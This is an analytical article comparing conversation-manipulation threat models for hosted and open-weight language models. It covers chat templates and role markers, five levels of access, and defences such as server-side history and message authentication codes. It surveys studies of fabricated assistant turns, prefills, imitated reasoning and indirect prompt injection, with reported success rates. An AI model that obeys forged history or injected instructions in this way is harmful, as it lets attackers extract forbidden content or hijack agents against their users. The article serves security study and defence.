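# How threat models for conversation manipulation differ between hosted and open-weight language models

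## How a conversation reaches a model, and who can write each part of it

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use these models as conversation partners, in products like ChatGPT and Claude, and as agents that search the web, write code or answer a company's customers. Developers train the models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with building weapons, and to put the instructions of the people they serve above those of strangers. Attackers try to defeat this training, some of them through conversation manipulation, which is any change to what the model reads, beyond an ordinary question, that makes it do what it would otherwise refuse or avoid. For example, an attacker might invent an earlier turn or hide an instruction in a web page that the model will open.

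A threat model sets out what an attacker wants and what the attacker can access. For conversation manipulation, it depends largely on where the model runs and who holds its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and people reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run them on suitable hardware. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition, which requires the developer to supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on arbitrary input. The important requirement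 for security is that the model can be run on arbitrary input. They describe a closed model as one that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) classes OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 as closed, and Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 as open-weight. A model can be both hosted and open-weight, as when a cloud company hosts Qwen for its customers, because "hosted" describes where a model runs and "open-weight" describes what its developer has published. When people contrast the two, they normally use "hosted" to mean a hosted model whose provider keeps the weights private.

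### From a list of messages to one sequence

A model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. If x is the text that stands before the reply and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reply, then

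P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Each factor has the form P(y_t | everything before t). Everything before t is the context, which consists of instructions, earlier turns, tool results and the model's own output so far. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which builds a small formal language for programs that call language models, gives the same rule for whole conversations. With prompts p and responses r, the model samples response r_{i+1} conditional on p₁ + r₁ + … + p_i + r_i + p_{i+1}, where + joins texts end to end. Earlier responses enter the formula in the same way as prompts, so it works the same way if someone replaces r₁ with text of the same form that the model never produced.

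The model keeps nothing between requests. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) represents a chat deployment as a pipeline in which the application builds a new context for every response from the stored history, any documents or tool outputs, and the current prompt. The application therefore provides the continuity a user experiences.

Applications store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user, assistant or tool) that identifies who it is from. A chat template turns this list into a single token sequence, with markers between the messages. These markers are often special tokens reserved in the vocabulary for this purpose. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running downloaded models, shows the same short chat formatted for two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. One template encloses each user message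 in a pair of markers and leaves the assistant's text unmarked, while the other puts a label in front of every message. A model performs drastically worse when it receives the wrong markers.

The template also ends the sequence with the marker that begins an assistant's turn, which is the only signal that the model should reply. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

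Suppose a shoe shop uses a model to answer its customers, and a customer asks about a parcel. When the customer sends a second question, the model reads the following sequence from top to bottom.

| Span | Marker that opens it | Text inside it | Who normally writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | The assistant works for a shoe shop, stays polite and may look up orders | The shop's developer |
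| 2 | User | A question about where an order is, with the order number | The customer |
| 3 | Assistant, reasoning | A note that the order number is present and a lookup will settle it | The model |
| 4 | Assistant, addressed to a tool | A query to the order database | The model |
| 5 | Tool | A record that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday | The shop's database |
| 6 | Assistant | A sentence that passes this on to the customer | The model |
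| 7 | User | A question about sending the parcel to a neighbour instead | The customer |
| 8 | Assistant | Nothing yet; the reply begins here | The model, one token at a time |

Whoever applies the template adds the markers. For a hosted model this is the provider, and for a local model it is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the model and decides what enters its context. The model originally generated spans 3, 4 and 6, but when it starts on span 8 they are text that the application has sent back, and the model has no copy of its own to check them against. The word "normally" in the last column therefore describes a convention that someone outside the model has to enforce.

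OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) defines an assistant message as one sampled from the language model. It also allows developers to send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never generated. The application always sets the role, not the model. Under the spec, system messages, which only OpenAI can write, outrank developer messages, and developer messages outrank user messages. Assistant and tool messages carry no authority, but a past assistant message remains in the context and still shifts the probabilities of what comes next.

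Role names differ between companies. At OpenAI, the shop's instructions in span 1 would go in a developer message, and OpenAI might insert a system message above it that the shop never sees. Anthropic's API has a system field that the developer fills in. The term "system prompt" usually covers both.

### Why a label does not prove who wrote a passage

Other fields of engineering have solved the problem of commands and data sharing a channel by separating them. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how callers could once control a telephone switch by whistling the right tone into the handset. Signaling System 7, standard from the 1980s, fixed this by sending control signals on a different channel from the voices. Similarly, when a program passes a user's entry to a database as a parameter, the database engine cannot run any of it as a command.

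Language models have no such second channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison with databases misleads engineers for this reason. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no separation between instructions and data. Training a model to prefer instructions, or marking passages as data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

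Role markers still carry information about where text came from. A careful host encodes a customer's typed imitation of a marker as ordinary text, so that real markers come only from the template. The marker in front of span 5 is then good evidence that the text came from a tool. But nothing guarantees that the marker will affect the model's behaviour as it should, because that effect is learned in training, like the effect of any other token.

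Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers matter. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role markers (system, user, reasoning, assistant, tool) and trained a probe, which is a simple linear classifier, to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a token. Because the text was the same in every class, the probe could learn only how the markers affect the activations. They then applied it to a two-turn conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probe gave the tokens of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning when the markers were correct, and 83 per cent when all markers were removed. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user markers, the reasoning passages still scored 85 per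 cent as reasoning and 2 per cent as user text.

The probe was responding to style, even though it had learned only markers. Ye and colleagues infer that the model represents having a role's label and sounding like that role as nearly the same thing, and that style has more influence when the two conflict. The pattern held in other models. In three of them, text written in a user's style but placed under a tool marker still registered as user text with a probability of 79 to 88 per cent. The gardening conversation is a single case, and a probe's reading of the activations does not by itself show what the model will do. But the researchers also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through injected text, and the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probe found the least confusion to 70 per cent where it found the most. This is a correlation, but it fits the mechanism they propose.

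The provider controls the markers, but anyone who can write text can choose its style. A threat model has to specify who can write each span, because the language model can't reliably identify who wrote it.

### Five levels of access

Access to a model runs along a spectrum. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, after which the developer can no longer update filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. Dividing the spectrum more finely, into five levels, helps when analyzing conversation manipulation.

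In a chat app, the user types messages and may upload files or set preferences. The provider writes the system prompt, stores the history, applies the template and opens the reply. Much of this is hidden from the user. Michaelov and colleagues report that nearly all closed chat products put a hidden, undocumented prompt before the user's first message. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT shortens very long conversations, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still read.

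Some chat windows give a visitor the powers of a developer who sends the conversation history through an API. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites a study by Kaya and colleagues (2026) of seventeen third-party chatbot plugins used on more than ten thousand websites. Eight of the plugins transmitted the history without an integrity check, so a visitor could forge it.

Some APIs store the conversation history on the server, so the developer sends only the new message and a reference to the stored conversation. OpenAI's guide to conversation state says a developer can either link each response to the previous one by its identifier or keep a lasting conversation object. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, but items in a conversation object have no such limit. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a similar beta feature, message threads, which expire five minutes after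 the last request.

Storing a conversation on the server guarantees that its history is genuine only if the store refuses entries from outside. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* lets a developer place up to 20 initial items in a new conversation, including messages with the assistant role, which the documentation describes as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". Developers can add more items later, again up to 20 at a time, according to OpenAI's reference for conversation items. Alibaba Cloud also accepts user, assistant, system and developer messages from the client when it creates a stored conversation. A provider could build a store that accepts assistant messages only if the model generated them, but these interfaces rely on developers not to submit fabricated ones.

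With some APIs, the client, meaning the developer's program, sends the whole conversation with each request. Anthropic's Messages API works this way by default, and according to its documentation, developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. This is useful for purposes such as showing the model an example of the answer format, but it also makes it easy to fabricate history, meaning earlier turns that never took place.

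Even here, the client cannot write some parts of the conversation. The provider applies the template, so the client supplies text and roles but no raw markers. Claude models after version 4.5 reject a prefill, which is text that someone other than the model places at the start of its reply. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a user reports that OpenAI's API always opens a new assistant message instead of continuing the old one, though official documentation is not the source of this claim. Providers also protect the model's reasoning. OpenAI returns it encrypted by default, for the developer to send back unchanged, and Anthropic's reasoning blocks carry a signature.

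When a company hosts an open-weight model developed by another organisation, the host's settings determine what a customer can write. Messages must also be converted into the format the model expects. For example, OpenAI's harmony package renders a list of messages into the exact token sequence that the gpt-oss models learned in training. A hosting company runs this step for its customers, while people who build their own serving software run it themselves.

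Hosts can be more permissive than the model's developer would be. In vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models, a client can switch off the marker that opens the reply by adding one field to the request, according to an automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to pass add_generation_prompt=False from client?*. A host that offers plain text completion with no template also lets the client write the markers. Another host of the same model may permit neither, so "tested through a third-party API" doesn't specify what the tester could control.

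When a model runs locally, the operator holds the weights, can use or ignore the template, and can put any token at any position. Hugging Face documents an ordinary setting that makes the model continue a half-written assistant message, and a variant that does the same inside the reasoning field. The operator can also read and change the activations, the intermediate values the model computes between input and output, and can retrain the weights until the model no longer refuses. Filters exist only if the operator installs them. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer cannot enforce output filtering on a local deployment, and that local deployment is always possible once the weights are out.

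The table sets out what an attacker who holds each level of access can control. It describes the usual arrangement at each level.

| | Chat app | API, server stores history | API, client sends history | Open-weight model, served by another company | Open-weight model, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No; preferences at most | The developer's part | The developer's part | Usually all; the host may add text | All |
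| User turns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool results | Only through content that a tool fetches | Yes, for the client's own tools | Yes, for the client's own tools | Yes, for the client's own tools | Yes |
| Past assistant turns | No, unless the app trusts the browser | Yes, where the store accepts client-written items | Yes | Yes, as a rule | Yes |
| Start of the reply | No | Rarely | On some models | Depends on the host | Yes |
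| Reasoning text | No | No | Can send it back, not rewrite it | Depends on the host | Yes |
| Special tokens | No | No | No | Depends on the host | Yes |
| Number of attempts | Provider's limits | Provider's limits and price | Provider's limits and price | Host's limits; other hosts exist | Limited only by hardware and time |
| Logging and filters | Provider's | Provider's | Provider's | Host's | None, unless the operator adds them |
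| Internal activations | No | No | No | No, as a rule | Read and change |
| Weights | No | No, apart from any fine-tuning service | No, apart from any fine-tuning service | Not on the host, but free to download | Read and change |

The largest jump in control over the conversation comes with an ordinary API key, which lets a developer write the system prompt, the tool results and all the earlier turns. Together these make up most of the context. Open weights also let the attacker write the remaining spans (the start of the reply, the reasoning and the markers), and they remove the provider's monitoring. An API customer's suspicious requests are logged and the provider can close the account, but nobody sees a local operator's failed attempts. The last two rows of the table cover attacks that change the model instead of the conversation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) draws the same distinction,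 noting that many attacks on the input apply to both closed and open-weight models, while changes to weights or internal states apply only to open-weight ones.

The fourth column is also less stable than it looks, because a customer blocked by one host can move to another, or download the weights and rent a machine. A determined attacker with enough hardware can therefore run any open-weight model as a local one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem because a release is irreversible and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove afterwards.

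### Two attackers with different victims

The table describes only the person who has access to the model, but many of the attacks in the news come from people who have no access to it.

Zingg and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections, both of which they attribute to an inference-time adversary, meaning an attacker who influences a finished model only through its inputs. In a jailbreak, the adversary talks to the model to get harmful output, such as instructions for building weapons. In an indirect prompt injection, the adversary targets other users by placing text where the model will read it. Their example is a vendor who hides instructions on a product page so that shopping agents buy a more expensive product. David C describes a company that asks a model to score CVs against its requirements, and a candidate who includes hidden instructions to approve the application.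 The company's own software passes those instructions to the model, so the candidate never needs access to the company's system.

The person at the keyboard is the attacker in the jailbreak, where the possible victims are third parties, but is the victim in the injection. An operator who wants forbidden output and an outside attacker who wants to hijack someone else's assistant can use very similar wording, and researchers sometimes study them together. Ye and colleagues count both as prompt injection whenever low-ranking text imitates a higher-ranking role. That grouping is reasonable for a study of mechanism, because the model makes the same error in both cases, but it is poor for a threat model, because the attackers and victims differ.

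An honest operator who learns of an injection attack will install the fix, but a person who uses a jailbroken model to cause harm has every reason not to. Zingg and colleagues make this point in comparing models with ordinary software, where each user who installs a patch shrinks the set of targets. When the harm falls on the general public, honest users protect nobody by patching their own copies, because the attacker keeps an unpatched copy.

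Opening the weights therefore changes the two threats by very different amounts. The operator who wants forbidden output moves from the left of the table to the far right. The outside attacker's access to the victim's context doesn't change. A web page is a tool result whether the agent runs on Claude or Qwen, and in either case the page's author cannot write the victim's system prompt or edit the victim's weights. But with a copy of the same weights, the author can test thousands of versions of the page in private and use the model's internals to guide the search. Zingg and colleagues report evidence that attacks built with knowledge of the weights can outperform the best attacks built without it, and that some also work on other models.

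Someone using another company's product may be after forbidden output, such as a visitor who wants a shoe shop's assistant to produce dangerous instructions. But a visitor who tries to get a refund approved against the shop's rules is attacking the shop, and counts as an outside attacker even though the text arrives as an ordinary user turn. OpenAI notes that users' goals may not align with the developer's. Some outside attackers have more access. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* considers adversaries who have compromised the database that holds the history, or who control another agent with write access to a shared memory. They can alter past assistant turns without being the operator. A threat model that includes an outside attacker is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which spans the attacker can write.

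### What a local test can show about narrower access

The levels nest, and that allows an inference from one to another. Let A be the set of contexts that an API client can cause a given model to read, and L the set that a local operator of the same model can produce. The local operator can produce any token sequence that fits, so L contains A. Let h(c) be the probability that the model gives a forbidden result from context c. Then

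max h(c) over A ≤ max h(c) over L.

A model that withstands everything a local operator can put into its context also withstands the subset that an API client can put there. The converse does not hold, because an API can block inputs that a local operator can use. For example, a test through an API that rejects prefills does not show how the model behaves when someone else writes the start of its reply.

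An attack that works through the API will also work locally, because the local operator can rebuild the same context, but an attack that works locally may be impossible to carry out through the API. A successful attack under wide access is therefore weak evidence that the hosted version is vulnerable, while a model's resistance under wide access is strong evidence that the hosted version will resist too.

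The inequality is about the worst case, and no tester ever finds the true maximum. Testers have a list of attacks and an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which an attack gets the forbidden result within a stated number of attempts. Suppose a local test combines rewording, fabricated history and prefills, and gets a forbidden result on six of 100 requests. Without the prefills the count could not be higher than six, so the result also serves as an upper limit for an API client who has only the other two methods and no more attempts than the tester had. A local test that used only prefills would provide no evidence about rewording, even if the tester's access allowed it. The inequality does not carry over to averages, because an average over many weak local attacks can easily be lower than the success rate of one good attack through an API.

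The inference also depends on the model being the same and in the same state. Michaelov and colleagues list several ways that models with the same name can differ. Providers update models, sometimes without notice; on one test of recognising prime numbers, performance varied by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, can change behaviour, as can the hardware, the software version and the rule for picking a token from the probabilities. Providers rarely disclose these details. Someone testing a model locally can also use the wrong chat template, and the results then come from a model that is not working properly.

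According to Michaelov and colleagues, the model in a hosted product may be surrounded by system prompts, filters, web search, user customisation, knowledge bases and hidden reasoning. A local operator could in principle copy a provider's hidden system prompt exactly, but would first have to learn its text. Filters will mostly make the product safer than the model alone. Stored memory and tools can make it less safe, because they bring in text from new sources and can turn a bad output into an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A local test that only counted forbidden answers did not measure such actions. Testing whether an agent leaks its user's files requires an agent with access to files.

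Finally, somebody must be able to run the wide test. Anyone can run it on an open-weight model, and the result applies to every host that serves the same weights faithfully. When a provider keeps the weights, only the provider, or a tester it grants unusual access, can put arbitrary tokens into the context. Outsiders who test a different, downloadable model may find attacks worth trying on the hosted one, but they can't use the inequality to draw conclusions about the hosted model, because h belongs to the model they tested.

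## Inventing earlier turns of a conversation

Many providers let the client supply the assistant's earlier messages and assume they are genuine. A dishonest client can therefore invent a message in which the assistant agrees to something that was never discussed.

### Why models go along with a false past

An assistant that has just agreed to help usually goes on to help, so a fabricated agreement makes compliance more likely, as a real one would. Conversely, *GRAF* (2025), which develops a multi-turn attack, argues from example conversations that a refusal or safety warning left in the history makes another refusal more likely. The attack therefore drops refused exchanges and removes warnings from the answers it keeps.

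Safety training may do little to counter invented assistant turns. According to *Trojan Horse Prompting* (2025), the assistant turns in a model's training conversations are correct and safe by construction, so nothing in training teaches the model to doubt a turn labeled as the assistant's. The paper compares this to a system that checks a password at login and then accepts every later request in the session.

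*Context Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of presenting the same invented exchange, which includes the model's supposed agreement, to four small open-weight models. In one, the user openly asks the model to continue a conversation that the user has supplied. In the other, the exchange is formatted as real chat history. The history format raised the success rate on three of the four models, from 39 to 91 per cent on ChatGLM2-6B, from 77 to 92 per cent on Vicuna-13B and from 53 to 73 per cent on Vicuna-7B. On InternLM-7B, the rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent.

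### Two routes for a false turn

An attacker who can write to the structured message list can add a false assistant message. The provider's template then puts a genuine assistant marker in front of it, so it is formatted exactly like a real one. Developers with an API key have this access wherever the API accepts assistant messages from the client, and so does anyone who runs a model locally.

Some website visitors can also invent earlier turns, without an API key, because some website plugins accept an unchecked conversation history from the visitor's browser. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) found eight such plugins on about 8,000 websites. All eight accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. Website owners could not see the forgery in the plugins' dashboards. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the developers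 of the most widely used plugin fixed it, but many other plugins remained vulnerable.

A person with only a chat window can type an invented exchange, including speaker labels, into a single user message. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) presents this as a way for chat-window users to invent earlier turns, which the API lets them do directly. It should be weaker than using the API, because the provider correctly marks the whole message as the user's. The attack relies on models inferring who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, a weakness that Ye and colleagues measured.

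Invented turns don't have to match the model's own chat template exactly. Wei and colleagues built false exchanges with the labels and separators of three chat templates and tried each on three models. When combined with a method for disguising the sensitive words in a request, the exchanges succeeded on 84 to 100 per cent of requests, whichever template the labels came from. A close match helped more when the attack relied on the fabricated agreement alone. On Vicuna-13B, the success rate was 95 per cent with the model's own labels and 68 per cent with OpenAI's. The researchers simulated the chat window through an API, so these figures don't account for whatever filtering a real chat product would add.

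An outside attacker can also plant fake conversation turns in a web page or document that someone else's agent will read. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which forged role markers inside tool output raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo, an agent benchmark, from 5 to 32 per cent.

### What the 2024 and 2025 studies found

For each experiment, Wei and colleagues drew at least 100 requests from a set of 520 harmful ones. A fabricated agreement alone succeeded on 92 per cent of requests to Vicuna-13B, but on only 4 per cent of those to GPT-3.5 and about 1 per cent of those to GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 had complied with 5 per cent of requests when asked directly, so the false history did not increase its compliance.

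Disguising the sensitive words as well raised the rates sharply, to 98 per cent on GPT-3.5, 61 per cent on GPT-4, 68 per cent on the smaller Llama 2 and 96 per cent on the larger. On GPT-3.5 most of the effect came from the disguise, which reached 93 per cent without the fabricated agreement. The agreement mattered more on the larger Llama 2, where it raised the rate from 73 to 96 per cent. These figures probably overstate the harm, because the main measure counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, including evasive or useless ones.

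In March 2025, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem showed in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* that several leading models of the time would answer requests they normally refuse, even when the requests were not disguised. In their Context Compliance Attack, the client sends an invented history in which the assistant has already discussed a sensitive subject and offered to go further, and the user's new message accepts the offer. The attack needs no search for special wording and no computation beyond the request itself.

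They tried it on 18 models with 11 tasks, which ranged from instructions for weapons, drugs and malware to a profane rant about inflation. They ran each task in five independent trials per model and counted it as a success if any trial produced the forbidden content. They checked all outputs by hand, which makes their successes more trustworthy than a keyword count. Microsoft's accompanying blog post, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, also gives the number of tasks as 11, but its table omits one that appears in the paper, a scene of sexual assault. The table below gives the paper's results for 11 of the 18 models.

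| Models | Tasks on which the attack succeeded, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Yi 1.5 34B, Gemini 2 Flash | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and 72B | 10 |
| GPT-4.5 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 8 |
| o1 | 6 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 0 |

The attack also worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for most tasks; the only task marked as a failure was an explicit sexual scene. The least and the most resistant models in the table are both open-weight. Llama 2's resistance is consistent with what Wei and colleagues found using only a fabricated agreement. The attack worked on every task against Llama 3.1, even though it is Llama 2's successor.

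Counting any success in five trials makes a model look weaker than a single attempt would. If each independent trial succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which is 67 per cent when p is 0.2. This matters less here because Russinovich and Salem report that most of the successes came on the first trial. A bigger problem is that they report no comparison with direct requests. Some models might well have written the profane rant, or a story about a fight, if asked directly. The weapons and drug tasks are better evidence that the false history made the difference.

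Russinovich and Salem also observed that a model that had complied on one subject could become more willing to discuss related ones. They give no figures for this, but the consistency explanation predicts it, since the history now contains the model's real answer as well as the invented one.

### Whether storing the history on a server prevents it

Microsoft states in the blog post that systems that keep the conversation on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, "are not susceptible to this attack". This is correct for the attack as Microsoft defines it, where the attacker is someone using the app. The attacker can add a new user message, but the server supplies all earlier turns from its own record.

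But the ChatGPT app is safe because its users can't write to the record, whereas developers can write to the conversations that OpenAI's API stores. According to OpenAI's *Items*, the reference for adding to these conversations, developers can insert assistant messages and records of file searches, including the text that the search supposedly returned. Microsoft's claim therefore holds for the ChatGPT app but would be wrong about OpenAI's stored conversations in general.

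Storing the conversation on the server also doesn't prevent imitated turns. If a user message contains an invented exchange, the server records it unchanged and the model reads it. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* makes the more general point that an integrity check can show that a history is the one the system stored, but not that its contents are true.

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) tested such a check on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*. Their software computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the history, after every turn and compared it before the next. It caught all 20 sessions in which they had rewritten an earlier assistant turn, but the researchers point out that this was certain in advance, because the same software made the changes and checked for them. It caught none of the 40 sessions in which they put the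 false content in the current prompt, as a fake search result or an overriding instruction, and the model accepted the falsehood in all 40. These misses are more informative because an imitated past turn would also arrive in the current prompt and pass the check, although none of the prompts tested contained one. Signing the history, Microsoft's other proposed remedy, has the same limit.

Microsoft adds that open-source models are "especially susceptible" because they depend on the client for the history. That is true when someone runs the model personally to get forbidden output, since no one else keeps the record. But a company that serves an open-weight model such as Qwen through its own website can store the conversations itself, and its visitors then have no more control over past turns than ChatGPT's users have.

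### Newer models

Later studies changed the attacker's goals as well as the models, so none of them directly updates Microsoft's table. Kaya and colleagues come closest to measuring how much an attacker gains from the assistant label. They simulated a shop's chatbot on 11 commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and placed the same kind of hostile instructions in either the user's message or a false assistant turn. The attacker wanted to break the shop's rules rather than the model developer's, by extracting the system prompt, getting free programming work, or making the chatbot post a malicious link through a notification tool. Each cell below is an average over the 11 models, with ten runs per model.

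| Attacker's aim | Shop's system prompt | Success from a user message | Success from a false assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | Few restrictions | 28% | 41% |
| Extract the system prompt | General restrictions | 0% | 38% |
| Get programming work | Few restrictions | 10% | 59% |
| Get programming work | General restrictions | 0% | 38% |
| Get programming work | Explicit ban on coding | 0% | 15% |
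| Misuse the notification tool | Few restrictions | 37% | 48% |
| Misuse the notification tool | General restrictions | 38% | 67% |

A stricter system prompt stopped user messages from getting programming work or extracting the prompt, but many of the same attempts succeeded when placed in a false assistant turn. Results varied widely between models and goals. Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote code for the attacker, but it misused the notification tool in all 30 runs with a false assistant turn and in none of the 30 with a user message. A model's resistance to one use of fabricated history therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another.

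Giovanny and colleagues tested newer models in June and July 2026 and got a very different result. They replaced one assistant reply in a 15-turn conversation with a false statement about a known fact, such as what one plus one equals, and counted how often the model affirmed the falsehood afterwards. GPT-5.4 Mini never did, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did in 0.1 per cent of later turns, and GLM-4.5-Air, which has open-weight ancestry, did in 2.5 per cent. When the current prompt instructed the models to treat the falsehood as true, GPT-5.4 Mini still never affirmed it, but the rate rose to 94 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 84 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air.

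On this evidence, inventing earlier turns is a weak way to make a model contradict information it has. The Context Compliance Attack may still work, because its invented turn only has to overcome a refusal to supply information the model already has.

Imitated text has kept working on some newer models. Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning that imitated the target model's own to user messages containing 313 harmful requests. This is different from inventing a past reply, but anyone with a chat window can also do it. The attack succeeded 17 to 52 per cent of the time on three sizes of GPT-5 and more than 80 per cent of the time on o4-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss models. Direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0 to 4 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed the model's characteristic style from the reasoning but kept the argument, the average success rate fell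 from 61 to 10 per cent.

Outside attackers have lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through planted text. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors could use any strategy, so these rates don't measure imitated turns alone. They could also see the conversation before their text, which a real outside attacker usually can't.

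The most noticeable change is that some models can now sometimes tell that a past turn is not theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied this with harmless preferences, such as preferring small-studio games to blockbusters. They inserted an assistant turn that argued for the option the model normally rejects, then asked for a final answer. The results show that recognising a forged turn and resisting it are partly separate. In 28 per cent of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but did not identify the turn as foreign when asked. In another 4 per cent, it identified the turn but still went along with it.

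Wang and colleagues also replaced assistant turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to spot the replacements. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers just asked the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replaced turn. An attacker has no reason to ask a model to look for replacements, so the unprompted rate is the relevant one for security.

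When Wang and colleagues warned models that someone might have tampered with their earlier text, detection and resistance both rose, but so did false alarms on genuine conversations. On transcripts of coding work, Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful runs, along with the runs that were not its own. A model that rejected every turn it had not written would also be less useful to developers who write assistant turns for legitimate reasons.

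## How hosted providers check and restrict the conversation

Models rarely detect a forged turn unless prompted to look for one, so to keep forgeries out, a provider has to check the conversation before it reaches the model. The provider can keep the history on its own servers, attach a cryptographic tag to text that the client will later send back, or reject requests with certain structures. All of these methods require requests to pass through the provider's software before they reach the model.

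### Keeping the history on the server

With server-side history, the client sends only its new message and an identifier for the stored conversation. The server adds the message to its record, applies the chat template to the whole conversation and runs the model. It then stores the reply and sends the client a copy. Editing that copy doesn't change what the model receives on later turns, because the server never reads it back.

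Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses server-side history to restrict developers. Developers can still write assistant messages into OpenAI's stored conversations. They can also avoid stored conversations by using a manual method that OpenAI still documents, in which the client builds the history from alternating user and assistant messages. Anthropic's message threads are optional too, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list their benefits as smaller requests and a faster first token, not security.

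Some customers don't want the provider to store anything, so OpenAI offers approved organisations zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, these customers have to send back the output of earlier turns in order, including the encrypted reasoning.

A server that holds the record can also track where each passage came from, which helps against outside attackers. Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the agent's session. Since 7 October 2026, its tool for opening web pages has accepted only addresses that have already appeared in a source such as a user's message, a search result or a page the tool opened earlier. It rejects addresses that appear only in the model's own output. Anthropic says this reduces the risk of data exfiltration, in which hidden instructions make an agent send private data to an attacker, for example as part of a web address. An attacker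 can still put a complete address on a web page in advance, but that address can't contain data the attacker hasn't seen.

### Signing text that the client sends back

A provider can leave the history with the client and still detect changes to it by using a message authentication code, or MAC. This is a function that takes a secret key k and some text and returns a short tag. Anyone who has the key can recompute the tag, but without the key there is no practical way to find the right tag for a new text. For a conversation, the generic construction is

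tag = MAC_k(earlier context, block)

where the block is a passage that the model has just produced and the earlier context is everything before it, including instructions and tool descriptions. The provider computes the tag when the model finishes the block, and returns both to the client. When the client later sends the conversation back, the provider recomputes the tag from the context and the block it has received. If the new tag equals the old one, neither part has changed.

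Suppose the shoe shop's instructions allow the assistant to track orders. The model writes a note about a customer's parcel, and the provider returns the note with the tag 58c1. A dishonest client then changes "track" to "refund" and sends everything back.

| | Earlier context received | Block received | Tag received | Tag the provider recomputes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | The assistant may track orders; the customer's question | The model's note | 58c1 | 58c1 | Match |
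| Dishonest client | The assistant may refund orders; the customer's question | The model's note | 58c1 | e07b | Mismatch |

The tags in this example are made up, and real ones are much longer. A random guess at an n-bit tag is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For four hexadecimal characters, that is one in 65,536, so a client could succeed by guessing repeatedly, but guessing a 128-bit tag is infeasible.

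The key has to be secret. Giovanny and colleagues could use a plain hash, which has no key, because their own software both stored and checked it. If the client held the hash, it could edit the history and compute a new hash to match.

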